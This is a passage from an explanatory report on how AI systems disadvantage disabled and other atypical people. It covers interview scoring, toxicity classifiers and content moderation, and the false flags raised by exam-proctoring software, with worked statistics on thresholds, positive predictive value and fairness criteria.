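| Concise answers | Emergency dispatch | People who need time to find words | A short written summary |
| Eye contact or expression | Acting on camera | Autistic and blind people, people with facial paralysis | Usually none needed |

Even when a feature is relevant to a job, the score should measure it in the way the job requires. Phone work requires that customers understand the employee, and a speech recognizer is a poor test of that. D.K.'s customers seem to have understood her even though Intuit's software did not recognize her speech correctly.

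The wording of the questions matters as much as the scoring. "Tell me about a time you handled change" leaves the applicant to guess what the employer wants. A clearer version would ask for one example, what the applicant did, and what happened, and would say how long the answer should be. The raters' scale shouldn't reward conciseness unless the job requires it, because recruiters will use the same scale to score applicants who opt out of automated scoring.

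Before using the scores, the employer can test whether they are affected by changes that have nothing to do with the quality of an answer. It could take the text of some good answers and repeat some words as a person who stutters might, or replace a tenth or half of the words with typical speech recognition errors. If the meaning is still clear to a reader but the score falls sharply, the model is penalizing the way a person speaks. If the product analyzes audio, the employer could also have an actor record the same words with and without long pauses. HireVue already measures how scores change when it removes phrases, so it should be able to run such tests for a customer.

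HireVue often cites an outside audit in which the firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing found that the assessments lived up to the company's claims about fairness and bias. According to SHRM, the firm clarified that it had examined one representative use, in early-career hiring, and had not audited all of HireVue's algorithms.

Applicants can catch some transcription errors, such as "bullet" for "bully", if the employer lets them correct the transcript before scoring. Checking a transcript takes time for longer answers and may be hard for people with dyslexia, so it should be optional. If a transcript needs many corrections, a person should rate the answer from the corrected text.

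Employers should also offer another format to anyone who asks, without requiring them to fail the recorded version first. HireVue's system has an accommodations button that can relax the time limits, but other requests go to the employer. D.K. knew whom to ask only because she already worked at Intuit, and according to the complaint she was afraid that asking to skip the video interview would hurt her chances. An invitation that lists the alternatives, such as written answers or a live conversation with a captioner, spares applicants from proposing one. Employers should provide captions without waiting for a request. Every applicant gets the same recorded questions, so an employer can have a person caption them once and check the result before any applicant sees them.

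## Moderating posts by and about disabled people and minority communities

Social media companies screen posts with models trained on human ratings, much as HireVue trains the models that score interviews. Because the screening software is also meant to protect people from abuse, its errors can harm a disabled user in two ways, by removing a harmless video about her own life and by leaving up insults under her next one.

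### How a harmless word raises the score

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a comment hateful, rude or abusive. Developers collect comments, pay people to label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The best-known example is Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. News sites and forums used it to screen comments, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day.

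Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels. The labels don't include the reason a comment is toxic. If a word appears more often in toxic comments than in others, giving higher scores to comments that contain it reduces the error, even if the word isn't an insult.

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, examined a large public set of comments that Jigsaw had released. Raters had labeled 8 percent of all the comments toxic, but 21 percent of those that mentioned mental illness (1,030 of 4,889). The odds of a toxic label were therefore about 0.09 for all comments and 0.27 for those about mental illness. A model given only the fact that a comment mentioned mental illness would best predict the raters' labels by roughly tripling the odds that it was toxic. Comments about mental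 illness also mentioned guns, drugs and homelessness unusually often, which gave the topic other unpleasant associations.

A single word can strongly affect a short comment's toxicity score because there are few other words to offset it. Perspective gave "I am a tall person" a score of 0.03 out of 1 and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. A website that held back every comment scoring above 0.4 would publish the first sentence but not the second. With a threshold of 0.7, it would publish both, along with "I am a person with mental illness", which scored 0.62.

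Such short sentences exaggerate the problem. Hutchinson and colleagues also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced a "he" or "she" in each with each of 56 phrases for disabled and non-disabled people. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for phrases the guidelines discourage, such as "an insane person". A shift of that size changes the outcome only for comments already close to the threshold, but people who often write about their disability run that risk more often.

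Perspective's scores date from 2020, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Jigsaw is phasing the service out and that platforms are turning to large language models instead. But the weakness has persisted in later software. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service labeled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people toxic, although 200 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 sentences.

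### Posts that disabled people lost

In *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 60 blind and low-vision TikTok users over a year. Twenty of them described moderation of their own posts or accounts. Twelve blamed technical causes. TikTok flagged one user's video under its child-safety rules when they wore a strapless dress. Their face often sits at the top of the picture, and they think the software mistook them for an undressed child. TikTok had no accessible warning that their face was badly placed.

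Another user posted a video about her father's abuse, with captions that quoted him. TikTok banned it for hate speech "in a split second", too fast for anyone to have reported it. She posted the same video without captions and nothing happened. This is better evidence than most personal accounts because she changed only the captions. But a friend with a hearing impairment relied on them, so the user had to explain the video to the friend by message.

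Fifteen of the 20 described social causes, including harassers who baited them. For example, a sighted user asks a mocking question about how a blind person uses the toilet, the blind user answers with an insult, and TikTok removes the answer. Some of these removals may have followed TikTok's rules, but they still leave the person who started the exchange unpunished.

The figure of 20 in 60 isn't a rate of wrongful removal, because the researchers recruited people through TikTok and added questions about moderation only after several participants had brought it up. They also had no access to TikTok's records, so the causes reported are the participants' own explanations, some of which are weaker than the caption case. One woman inferred that TikTok hid her dance videos because she is blind, since videos in which she only talked got far more views, but viewers may have preferred the talking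 videos.

In a broader study covering several platforms, *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 disabled people who post publicly and interviewed 20 of them. Nearly all had received hate because of their disability, and some had also lost posts. TikTok took down one woman's video of herself trying on swimsuits, although she could find 50 similar videos by women whose bodies looked alike. She has dwarfism, which makes her look younger, and TikTok also blocked her from livestreaming after harassers reported her in large numbers as underage. She sent TikTok her ID several times, but regained access almost two years later, when a relative contacted an employee. People in the European Union can now contest such decisions under the Digital Services Act.

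Neither study could compare removal rates for disabled people's posts with those for other people's posts. The platforms could do so for at least some disabilities by sampling posts from communities such as BlindTok and having people recheck the removals.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets. All five classifiers rated tweets in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that another 2019 study, by Sap and colleagues, found models up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias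 in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites the same study as finding a false positive rate of up to 46 percent.

Part of the bias came from the labels. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap's group, found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a model trained on their labels would make both errors.

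The newer evidence on dialect is less direct. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model that is several years old, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open language models on the same texts in both varieties, and the label for positive or negative sentiment changed in 15 to 53 percent of the pairs. This shows that newer models still react to dialect, but not that they would remove more posts, because sentiment isn't toxicity and a label can change in either direction. It is still unclear whether the latest moderation models over-flag African American English.

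Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group has taken up as a sign of pride or friendship. A 2021 test suite called HateCheck included harmless sentences containing them. Sabadin and colleagues report that four models classified only about 18 to 40 percent of these sentences correctly, and the two commercial services did worst. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data included plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

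Chance and Chang asked the same question of eight newer systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose language models. They used 300 posts, each containing a racist, homophobic or sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had rated each post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from a kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. For the racist slur, kappa was at or below zero for nearly every system. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use.

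Two features of the study make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. WildGuard's developers designed it to judge requests that people make to chatbots, not standalone posts. And the researchers asked the raters to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, whereas the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The systems, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Those models may do better, but a platform choosing cheap software to screen millions of posts may not use them.

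### Abuse that the software underrates

In ADL's 2024 survey of American adults, *Online Hate and Harassment*, 45 percent of disabled people had experienced harassment, compared with 36 percent of others. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether software recognizes such abuse. It compared how seven AI systems, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated 200 comments, of which 175 were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people.

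| Who or what rated the 175 ableist comments | Average toxicity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 |
| Four language models | 5.3 to 6.9 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 3.3 to 4.0 |

The gap between disabled people's ratings and the classifiers' scores is hard to interpret, because some classifiers estimate the probability that a comment is toxic rather than how toxic it is. Even so, if the scores and ratings ranked the comments similarly, they would be strongly correlated. Perspective's rank correlation with disabled people's ratings was only 0.36.

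The largest disagreements involved comments that sound friendly. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.7, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. A low score isn't always a moderation error, because a platform could reasonably decide not to remove a remark like that even if it hurts. But the low score does matter if the platform uses it to decide which comments to warn about or hide.

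Language models also made the opposite mistake. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.3 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. The comment was advocacy, and the models seem to have reacted to the slur it quoted.

These results are already out of date. A year later, in *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had eight language models and 175 disabled people in the United States and India rate 100 of the comments. This time the American models overrated the harm. In the earlier study, Gemini gave ableist comments an average ableism score of 5.5, while disabled people gave them 7.2. In the later study, a newer Gemini gave them 9.3, while disabled Americans gave them 6.5. The American models rated the harmless comments low, at 0.7 to 2.0, which is encouraging for people posting about their own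 lives, although there were only 15 harmless comments. Models built in India tended to underrate the harm. All eight models were more tolerant of ableism when the comment was in Hindi.

### Why the same system makes both errors

Hartmann and colleagues' results show how software can be too strict and too lenient at once. HateXplain is a collection of short posts, many with explicit language. ToxiGen consists largely of computer-generated sentences that express prejudice without slurs.

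| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful posts missed, HateXplain | Harmless sentences flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful sentences missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |

All three services flagged many harmless posts that used explicit language and missed most of the hate that was phrased politely. One would expect this if the scores depend mainly on vocabulary.

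The threshold explains some of the misses. Perspective would score a hateful ToxiGen sentence higher than a harmless one about 83 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. But it would also have flagged even more of the harmless HateXplain posts, and on that dataset Perspective ranked such pairs correctly only 70 percent of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems both flag harmless messages and miss abuse because they classify messages by their words rather than by what the messages do. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on pairs of harmful and harmless sentences that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the sentences less well than a native speaker. One system made both errors most often in the same language. The researchers acknowledge that the best evidence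 for over-flagging comes from dialects of English, while the best evidence for missed abuse comes from languages with little training data, so the claim that the same people suffer from both is partly an inference. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a safety company.

In the baited TikTok users' conversations, the mocking question contains no abusive word but the angry reply does, so a classifier that reads one message at a time will tend to miss the mockery and flag the reply.

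Some abuse stays up because platform rules permit it, so even a perfect classifier enforcing those rules would not remove it. Several creators in Heung and colleagues' 2024 study reported ableist comments and learned that the comments broke no rule. One had reported the word "cripple", used as an insult. Another said that a commenter could get away with "Survival of the fittest". Tech Policy Press' *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability* explains that many platforms don't recognize ableism as hate speech, so it can't be removed on that ground.

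### Hiding people to protect them

In 2019, a leaked extract from TikTok's rulebook showed that the company had told moderators to suppress videos by disabled people, including people with autism, Down's syndrome or facial disfigurements. TikTok said it did this because these users were more likely to be bullied. The policy did nothing about the bullies, and it reduced the audience of people who had broken no rules and might not have known their videos were being suppressed. TikTok apologized and withdrew it.

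A platform can produce a similar effect without writing such a rule. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) explains that TikTok's recommendation algorithm may learn to show some people's videos less because similar videos have attracted negative reactions. If viewers respond badly to disabled people, the algorithm could limit their reach as the 2019 rule did. Reduced reach is also hard to contest because users receive no removal notice to appeal. One blind user told Lyu and colleagues that her followers had stopped getting notifications of her livestreams, so she had to invite them one by one, waiting while a screen reader read out each name.

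In January 2025, Meta decided to stop scanning proactively for milder violations. This should reduce wrongful removals by software, but it relies more on users to report abuse, a process the disabled creators found slow and often useless. Meta also changed its hateful conduct rules that month. They now allow users to call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender, which permits some uses of a disability as an insult.

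Platforms are also replacing Perspective with language models, which lets many of them write their policy in a prompt instead of retraining a classifier. A platform can then change its policy in an afternoon, but it still has to check whether the model follows the new version.

### What the remedies cost

Labels from the affected community address the problem at its source, because raters who know the dialect or live with the disability are less likely to mistake a friendly remark for abuse, or the reverse. A few such raters are not enough, because communities disagree among themselves. Disabled people in India rated both ableist and harmless comments as more toxic than disabled Americans did, and the correlation between the two groups' toxicity ratings was only about 0.5. Platforms should also pay these raters properly, since they have to read a great deal of abuse aimed at people like themselves.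 Better labels may still not be enough. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* points out that a model can learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels. Its technique for making a model ignore dialect reduced false positives on African American English by only 2.2 to 3.2 percent.

Models that use context could help most with reclaimed slurs and baited replies. A model given both the mocking question and the blind user's answer might detect who started the exchange, though none of the studies above tested this. Accounting for the speaker's identity is harder, because a platform would have to ask users about their race, sexuality or disability, or guess. Many people would rightly refuse to tell a social media company, and a wrong guess would create a new kind of error.

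Chance and Chang tested putting definitions of reclaimed and abusive uses into the prompt. This moved GPT-4o and two other models closer to the community's judgments but made Llama 3 and another model worse. The models' written explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label the models chose, so a fluent explanation isn't proof that a model applied the definitions.

Narrower rules are the simplest remedy. When the researchers added a sentence allowing reclaimed language to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the model finds reclaimed uses without mislabeling abusive ones. But the model hadn't become better at telling the two apart. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for abusive ones, so some real abuse would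 get through as well. Narrow rules also don't help if the software doesn't follow them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 defines hate as only content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, yet it flagged many reclaimed uses as hate.

User-controlled filters avoid the need for one rule for everybody. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, showed designs for such filters to 23 disabled social media users. Most preferred choosing which types of ableism to filter over setting an overall intensity, because choosing types let them know what the filter would catch. They liked warnings that let them decide whether to look. Those who had tried platforms' existing word filters found them laborious and unreliable, and many doubted that AI would recognize ableism or leave reclaimed words alone.

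Filters put the work on the people who receive the abuse and leave the abuse visible to everyone else, so participants also wanted platforms to put warnings on ableist posts for all users. Mistakes by filters do little harm, though. If a filter wrongly hides a post, the writer loses one reader, who can still open the post if the filter covers it with a warning instead of deleting it.

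## Setting the threshold and counting the people wrongly flagged

A wrong flag on a licensing exam can delay someone's career, a more serious harm than losing a reader because a post was wrongly hidden. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore know roughly how many honest people will score above it.

### From a flag to the chance of cheating

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Of all the people who take an exam, a share b × s are cheaters whom the software flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are honest people whom it flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

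PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

For the earlier hypothetical exam with 50 cheaters among 1,000 people, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 30 percent, as before. If only 1 percent cheat, the PPV drops to 7.5 percent, although the software hasn't changed. A vendor therefore can't give one PPV that holds for every exam.

By the same formula, a flag multiplies the odds that someone cheated by s / f. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) works out an example for iBorderCtrl, a European project to detect lies told by travelers. The calculation assumes that the system flags 74 percent of liars and 24 percent of truthful people, so a flag roughly triples the odds. If 5 percent of travelers lie, only about 14 percent of those flagged are liars.

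*A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021) reports better rates from a laboratory test. On average, people using an experimental tool wrongly labeled 1.9 percent of honest cases as cheating and missed 21 percent of the real ones. With the comparison method, they wrongly labeled 31 percent and missed 50 percent. At the tool's rates, 69 percent of flagged cases would be real cheating in an exam where 5 percent cheat, and 30 percent would be where 1 percent do.

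Some accuracy figures use a threshold that suits exams badly. Hao and Fauss describe the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest people flagged equals the share of cheaters missed. If that rate is 10 percent and 1 percent of test takers cheat, only about 8 percent of the people flagged are cheaters.

### The California bar exam

California first gave its bar exam online in October 2020, using ExamSoft's software. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) explains that an AI tool checked each recording for anomalies, such as a drink within view or a test taker leaving the area, and that a human proctor checked separately. State bar staff then reviewed the flagged videos, sent some applicants notices of possible violations, and decided which notices to affirm. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions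 had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives the counts.

| Stage | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the exam online | 8,920 | |
| Flagged | 3,190 (36% of test takers) | 100% |
| Received a notice | 432 | 13.5% |
| Violation affirmed by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 1.5% |
| Still pending on that date | 6 | 0.2% |

Some reports give 9,301 test takers, which would make the flagged share 34 percent. The State Bar of California explained that 9,301 people took the exam, 8,920 of them online. According to its annual report, 380 people took it in person, including some whose accommodations the State Bar could not arrange remotely. The flag counts therefore leave out some disabled applicants, possibly including those the software would have been most likely to flag.

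The 1.5 percent isn't a PPV for cheating, because some of the 47 confirmed violations were for having food or drink in the exam area, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). An unconfirmed flag also doesn't prove innocence. The reviewers required clear and convincing evidence, and someone who read notes outside the camera's view would have left little evidence.

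Still, most of the flagged people were probably honest, as EFF, an American digital rights group, argued at the time. Many users of Lenovo laptops seem to have been flagged because the software couldn't use their microphones. Even if the number of flagged people who cheated was ten times what the state bar confirmed, 85 percent of those flagged would have been honest. The false positive rate is easier to estimate than the PPV, because nearly everyone who took the exam was probably honest. It is about a third whether we use the confirmed number of cheaters or ten times that number. The sensitivity is unknown, since nobody seems to have published a count of violations among the 5,730 people who weren't flagged.

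A system that looks for many things at once can flag a third of honest people. If nine independent triggers each go off for 5 percent of honest people, 37 percent will set off at least one (1 − 0.95⁹). Requiring several triggers helps less than it seems to. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person half a percent of the time, and flags anyone with 15 matches. Because any 15 indicators count, the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, even though the chance of matching 15 particular indicators is practically zero.

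New York, which also gave its exam remotely in October 2020, investigated 13 of its 5,150 test takers. When ABA Journal reported on the cases, New York had closed nine without further action and four were pending. New York would not say how many people were initially flagged, so its investigations are best compared with California's 432 notices rather than California's 3,190 flags. Even on that basis, California sent notices to 4.8 percent of its online test takers, while New York investigated 0.25 percent. It seems unlikely that Californians broke the rules 19 times as often. Greg Sarab, who runs a rival software company, suggested that some states may have ignored harmless behavior, such as a glance off-screen, that others pursued.

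### Why a stricter threshold widens the gap between groups

California's figures don't show whether atypical people were flagged more often. An invented example shows how that could happen, even if they cheat no more than anyone else. Suppose software scores each test taker's behavior. Honest people with typical habits average 30, and honest people with atypical habits, such as looking away to think, average 35. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

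| Threshold | Typical honest people flagged | Atypical honest people flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 60 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removes more than 90 percent of the wrong flags in both groups, but it increases the ratio between the groups. The ratio grows because a bell curve falls off faster further from its average, and the threshold is always closer to the atypical group's average. An auditor who looks only at the ratio would prefer the threshold of 40, which wrongly flags far more people in both groups.

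Pollanen finds the same pattern in systems that count matches. In an example with two neighborhoods, innocent residents average 0.5 matches in one and 2 in the other, because the second is watched more closely. If three matches trigger a flag, the system flags 1.4 percent of innocent people in the first neighborhood and 32 percent in the second. Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold can't remove such a gap, which is true if the same threshold applies to everyone. Requiring six matches in the second neighborhood would lower its rate to 1.7 percent, but the system would also catch fewer real offenders there.

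Suppose that 10,000 people take the invented exam, 1 percent of them cheat, and a tenth of the honest ones are atypical. At a threshold of 50, the software has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 80 of the 100 cheaters. It also flags 203 typical honest people and 66 atypical ones. Of the 349 people flagged, 23 percent cheated. Atypical people make up a tenth of the honest group but about a quarter of those wrongly flagged.

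A threshold of 60 would wrongly flag 18 people instead of 269 but miss 56 of the 100 cheaters instead of 20. The estimate for cheaters assumes that their scores also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which puts their average at about 58 if 80 percent of them exceed 50. The software would flag 62 people, of whom 44, or 71 percent, would be cheaters. About a third of the 18 people wrongly flagged would be atypical.

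A flag is also weaker evidence against an atypical person. If atypical people cheat as often as others and get caught as often when they do, then at a threshold of 50 the software flags 8 atypical cheaters alongside the 66 honest atypical people. A flagged atypical person therefore has an 11 percent chance of having cheated, compared with 26 percent for a flagged typical person.

Common tests for unfairness can miss this gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the most favored group's rate. If "selected" means "not flagged", the rates for honest people at a threshold of 50 are 93.3 and 97.7 percent, a ratio of 0.95, which passes easily. Even at a threshold of 40, where the software flags nearly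 a third of honest atypical people, the ratio is 0.82 and still passes. Auditors should compare the shares of honest people flagged as well as the shares cleared.

### Choosing a rule for raising flags

Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If p is the chance that a person with a given score cheated, flagging that person makes sense when p times the harm of missing a cheater is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of a wrong flag. In the invented example, a typical person who scores exactly 50 has about a 5 percent chance of having cheated, so a threshold of 50 treats missing a cheater as about 19 times as harmful as a wrong flag. At 60, the chance is 47 percent, so a threshold there treats the two errors as about equally harmful.

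A low threshold can be reasonable if a flag has no consequences for the person flagged. Amy Nuñez, the California state bar's director of admissions, told Bloomberg Tax that more than 3,000 flags were "not alarming" given the number of applicants. That may be fair for the 2,758 people whose flags the staff dropped before sending a notice. But another 379 people received a notice that the state bar did not affirm, and lawyers for some applicants described panic.

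The table applies several rules to the 10,000 invented test takers.

| Rule | Cheaters flagged, of 100 | Typical honest people flagged | Atypical honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50 | 80 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| One threshold of 60 | 44 | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| Separate thresholds, 50 for typical and 55 for atypical people | 78 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Random check of 349 people | 3 or 4 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
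| The highest 20% of scores | 97 | 18% | 33% |

The detection figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that cheaters score far above honest people. In the Twente experiment with Proctorio, the cheaters mostly looked ordinary. The more cheaters' scores overlap with everyone else's, the smaller the advantage of flagging by score over checking people at random.

Separate thresholds equalize the false positive rates here but miss about two more cheaters. The usual objection, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises, is that people with the same score get different treatment. But a score of 50 means about a 2 percent chance of having cheated for an atypical person and 5 percent for a typical person. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines a standard of fairness that applies one threshold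 to each person's probability of a violation. Under that standard, the atypical group's score threshold would be about 54 instead of 50, and the software would flag 3 percent of the group's honest members.

The practical objection is stronger. An examiner would have to know who belongs to the atypical group, and many people don't disclose a disability. A single adjustment also wouldn't suit a group that includes both people with tremors and people with facial paralysis.

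Comparing people with their own baseline avoids sorting them into groups. Suppose a person's honest scores have a standard deviation of 6 from exam to exam, and the software averages four earlier sessions. The difference between a new score and that average has a standard deviation of 6 × √(1 + 1/4), or 6.7. If the software flags anyone who scores more than 13.4 points above their own average, it will flag 2.3 percent of honest people, whether their average is 30 or 35. But if pain or medication makes someone's scores vary by 9 instead of 6, that person's risk of being wrongly flagged is about 9 percent. The method also misses anyone who cheated in the earlier sessions, and it requires the college to keep records of how students behave.

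Random checks give every honest person the same chance of review, but they find few cheaters. They are more useful for estimating how many violations the system misses. If California had reviewed a random 300 of the 5,730 people it didn't flag and found no violations, the violation rate among them would probably have been below 1 percent. That could still mean up to 57 missed violations, more than the 47 it confirmed, so estimating the system's sensitivity takes a larger sample. Reviewers would also miss cheating that the camera didn't record.

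**A fixed quota**, such as the top 20 percent that the Technical University of Eindhoven advised reviewing, makes the staff's workload predictable. In the example it catches nearly all the cheaters, but 95 percent of the people under review are honest, and an atypical honest person is almost twice as likely to be reviewed as a typical one. Because a quota allocates reviewers' time, being in the top fifth should never count as evidence of cheating.

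A college that wants to use movement scores at all would do best to set a high threshold and also review a random sample of the recordings below it. The high threshold limits the number of people wrongly flagged, and the sample shows roughly what the threshold misses.

### When groups really do cheat at different rates

In the example, both groups cheat equally often. If they didn't, no choice of thresholds could in general make every error measure equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the PPV formula to show why:

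f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × s

Suppose 5 percent of one group cheat and 2.5 percent of another. In both groups, the software flags 80 percent of cheaters, and 30 percent of the people it flags have cheated (a PPV of 30 percent). It then flags 9.8 percent of honest people in the first group and 4.8 percent in the second, about twice the rate. If the software instead flagged 10 percent of honest people in both groups and still caught 80 percent of cheaters, the PPV would be 30 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second.

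The result came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, which was possible because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the White defendants. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace similar conflicts between definitions of fairness back to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that approximate fairness is achievable, although exact fairness is not.

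An examiner who can't equalize every error rate across groups has to decide which matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a flag only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates matter most when it leads to detention. A zero on an exam is much closer to detention than to a second look. If a professor enters the zero before hearing from the student, as at Broward College, equal false positive rates should come first.

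A fair system can look biased when groups have different base rates of cheating. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a single threshold on the true probability of cheating will then typically produce different false positive rates. Equal error rates can also lead to different shares of each group being flagged. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 33 and 10 percent, where the system flags 70 percent of true cases and 30 percent of the others in both groups. Overall, it flags 43 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second.

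A vendor needs evidence that the base rates differ before using this argument to excuse a gap. To settle the matter, someone would have to check whether people with the same score cheat equally often in both groups, which requires knowing who cheated. No study seems to have measured whether disabled test takers cheat more or less often than others.

Examiners' own rules can also create a difference in base rates. For example, Duolingo prohibits looking away from the screen, so people who look away to think have a higher base rate of rule-breaking by definition.

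## Testing a system on disabled and other atypical people

An examiner can't decide which error rates to equalize until someone has measured them. That requires testing the system on people whose conduct the organizers know, including enough people who move, speak or work differently from most.

### Running the trial

The organizers first write down what counts as a violation and how they will know that one happened. In an exam trial, the violation might be reading an answer from a phone. The organizers assign the roles, so they know who was supposed to cheat, and a second camera behind each tester can confirm that people kept to their roles. The organizers shouldn't take the definition from the software. If they counted looking away as a violation, as Duolingo's rules do, then flagging an honest tester who looked away would not count as a false positive.

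Testers can use a product's known problems to decide whom to recruit. Ohio State University tells instructors that Honorlock's photo ID check and room scan can be difficult for people with motor disabilities, low vision or blindness, and that Honorlock may flag behavior that matches a student's approved accommodations. A trial of Honorlock therefore needs a blind student, someone who can't lift a laptop to show the room, and someone who takes breaks. It also needs people who mutter in another language while they work, and people with old laptops and poor webcams.

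If a tester can't get past the ID check, the organizers should record a failure. Otherwise, the results will leave out the people who have the most trouble with the software, because they never got far enough for it to flag them.

The testers then take a full-length exam honestly, at home on their own computers, with a bonus for a good score to encourage concentration. Anyone who would normally have accommodations should have them in the trial. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, makes the same point about hiring, where an assessment that predicts well on average may screen out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job.

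The trial should also include the people who run the exam. Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage* describes Courtney Bergan, who had approval to take breaks between sections of the LSAT to use the restroom, eat and take medication. Her remote proctor told her that she couldn't use the restroom and had to stay in view of the camera while taking her medication. A test of the software alone would not reveal this kind of problem. Shih and colleagues proposed comparing proctors who use the team's gaze tool with proctors working alone and with software working alone. Running that comparison with disabled testers would show whether human review removes false flags or adds to them.

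Some testers have to cheat, so that the trial also measures the software's sensitivity. They should choose their own methods, as the students at Twente did, and the proctors shouldn't know which testers are cheating. Some of the cheaters should be disabled, because the software may also be worse at catching people whose behavior it misreads.

A trial needs a much higher share of cheaters than a real exam has, and this inflates the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who cheated. Suppose 50 of 200 testers cheat, and the software flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the honest testers. It flags 40 cheaters and 15 honest people, so 73 percent of those flagged cheated. In a real exam where 5 percent cheat, only 30 percent of those flagged would be cheaters. A vendor should publish the value for a real exam, or both error rates so that a buyer can calculate it.

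The organizers should report errors separately for each group of people and each type of flag. But with so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. Ten groups and six types of flag make 60 comparisons, and about three would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the software treated everyone alike. The organizers should name the few comparisons that matter most before the trial and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

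### How many testers a trial needs

Suppose the software flags none of the n honest testers. The highest false positive rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

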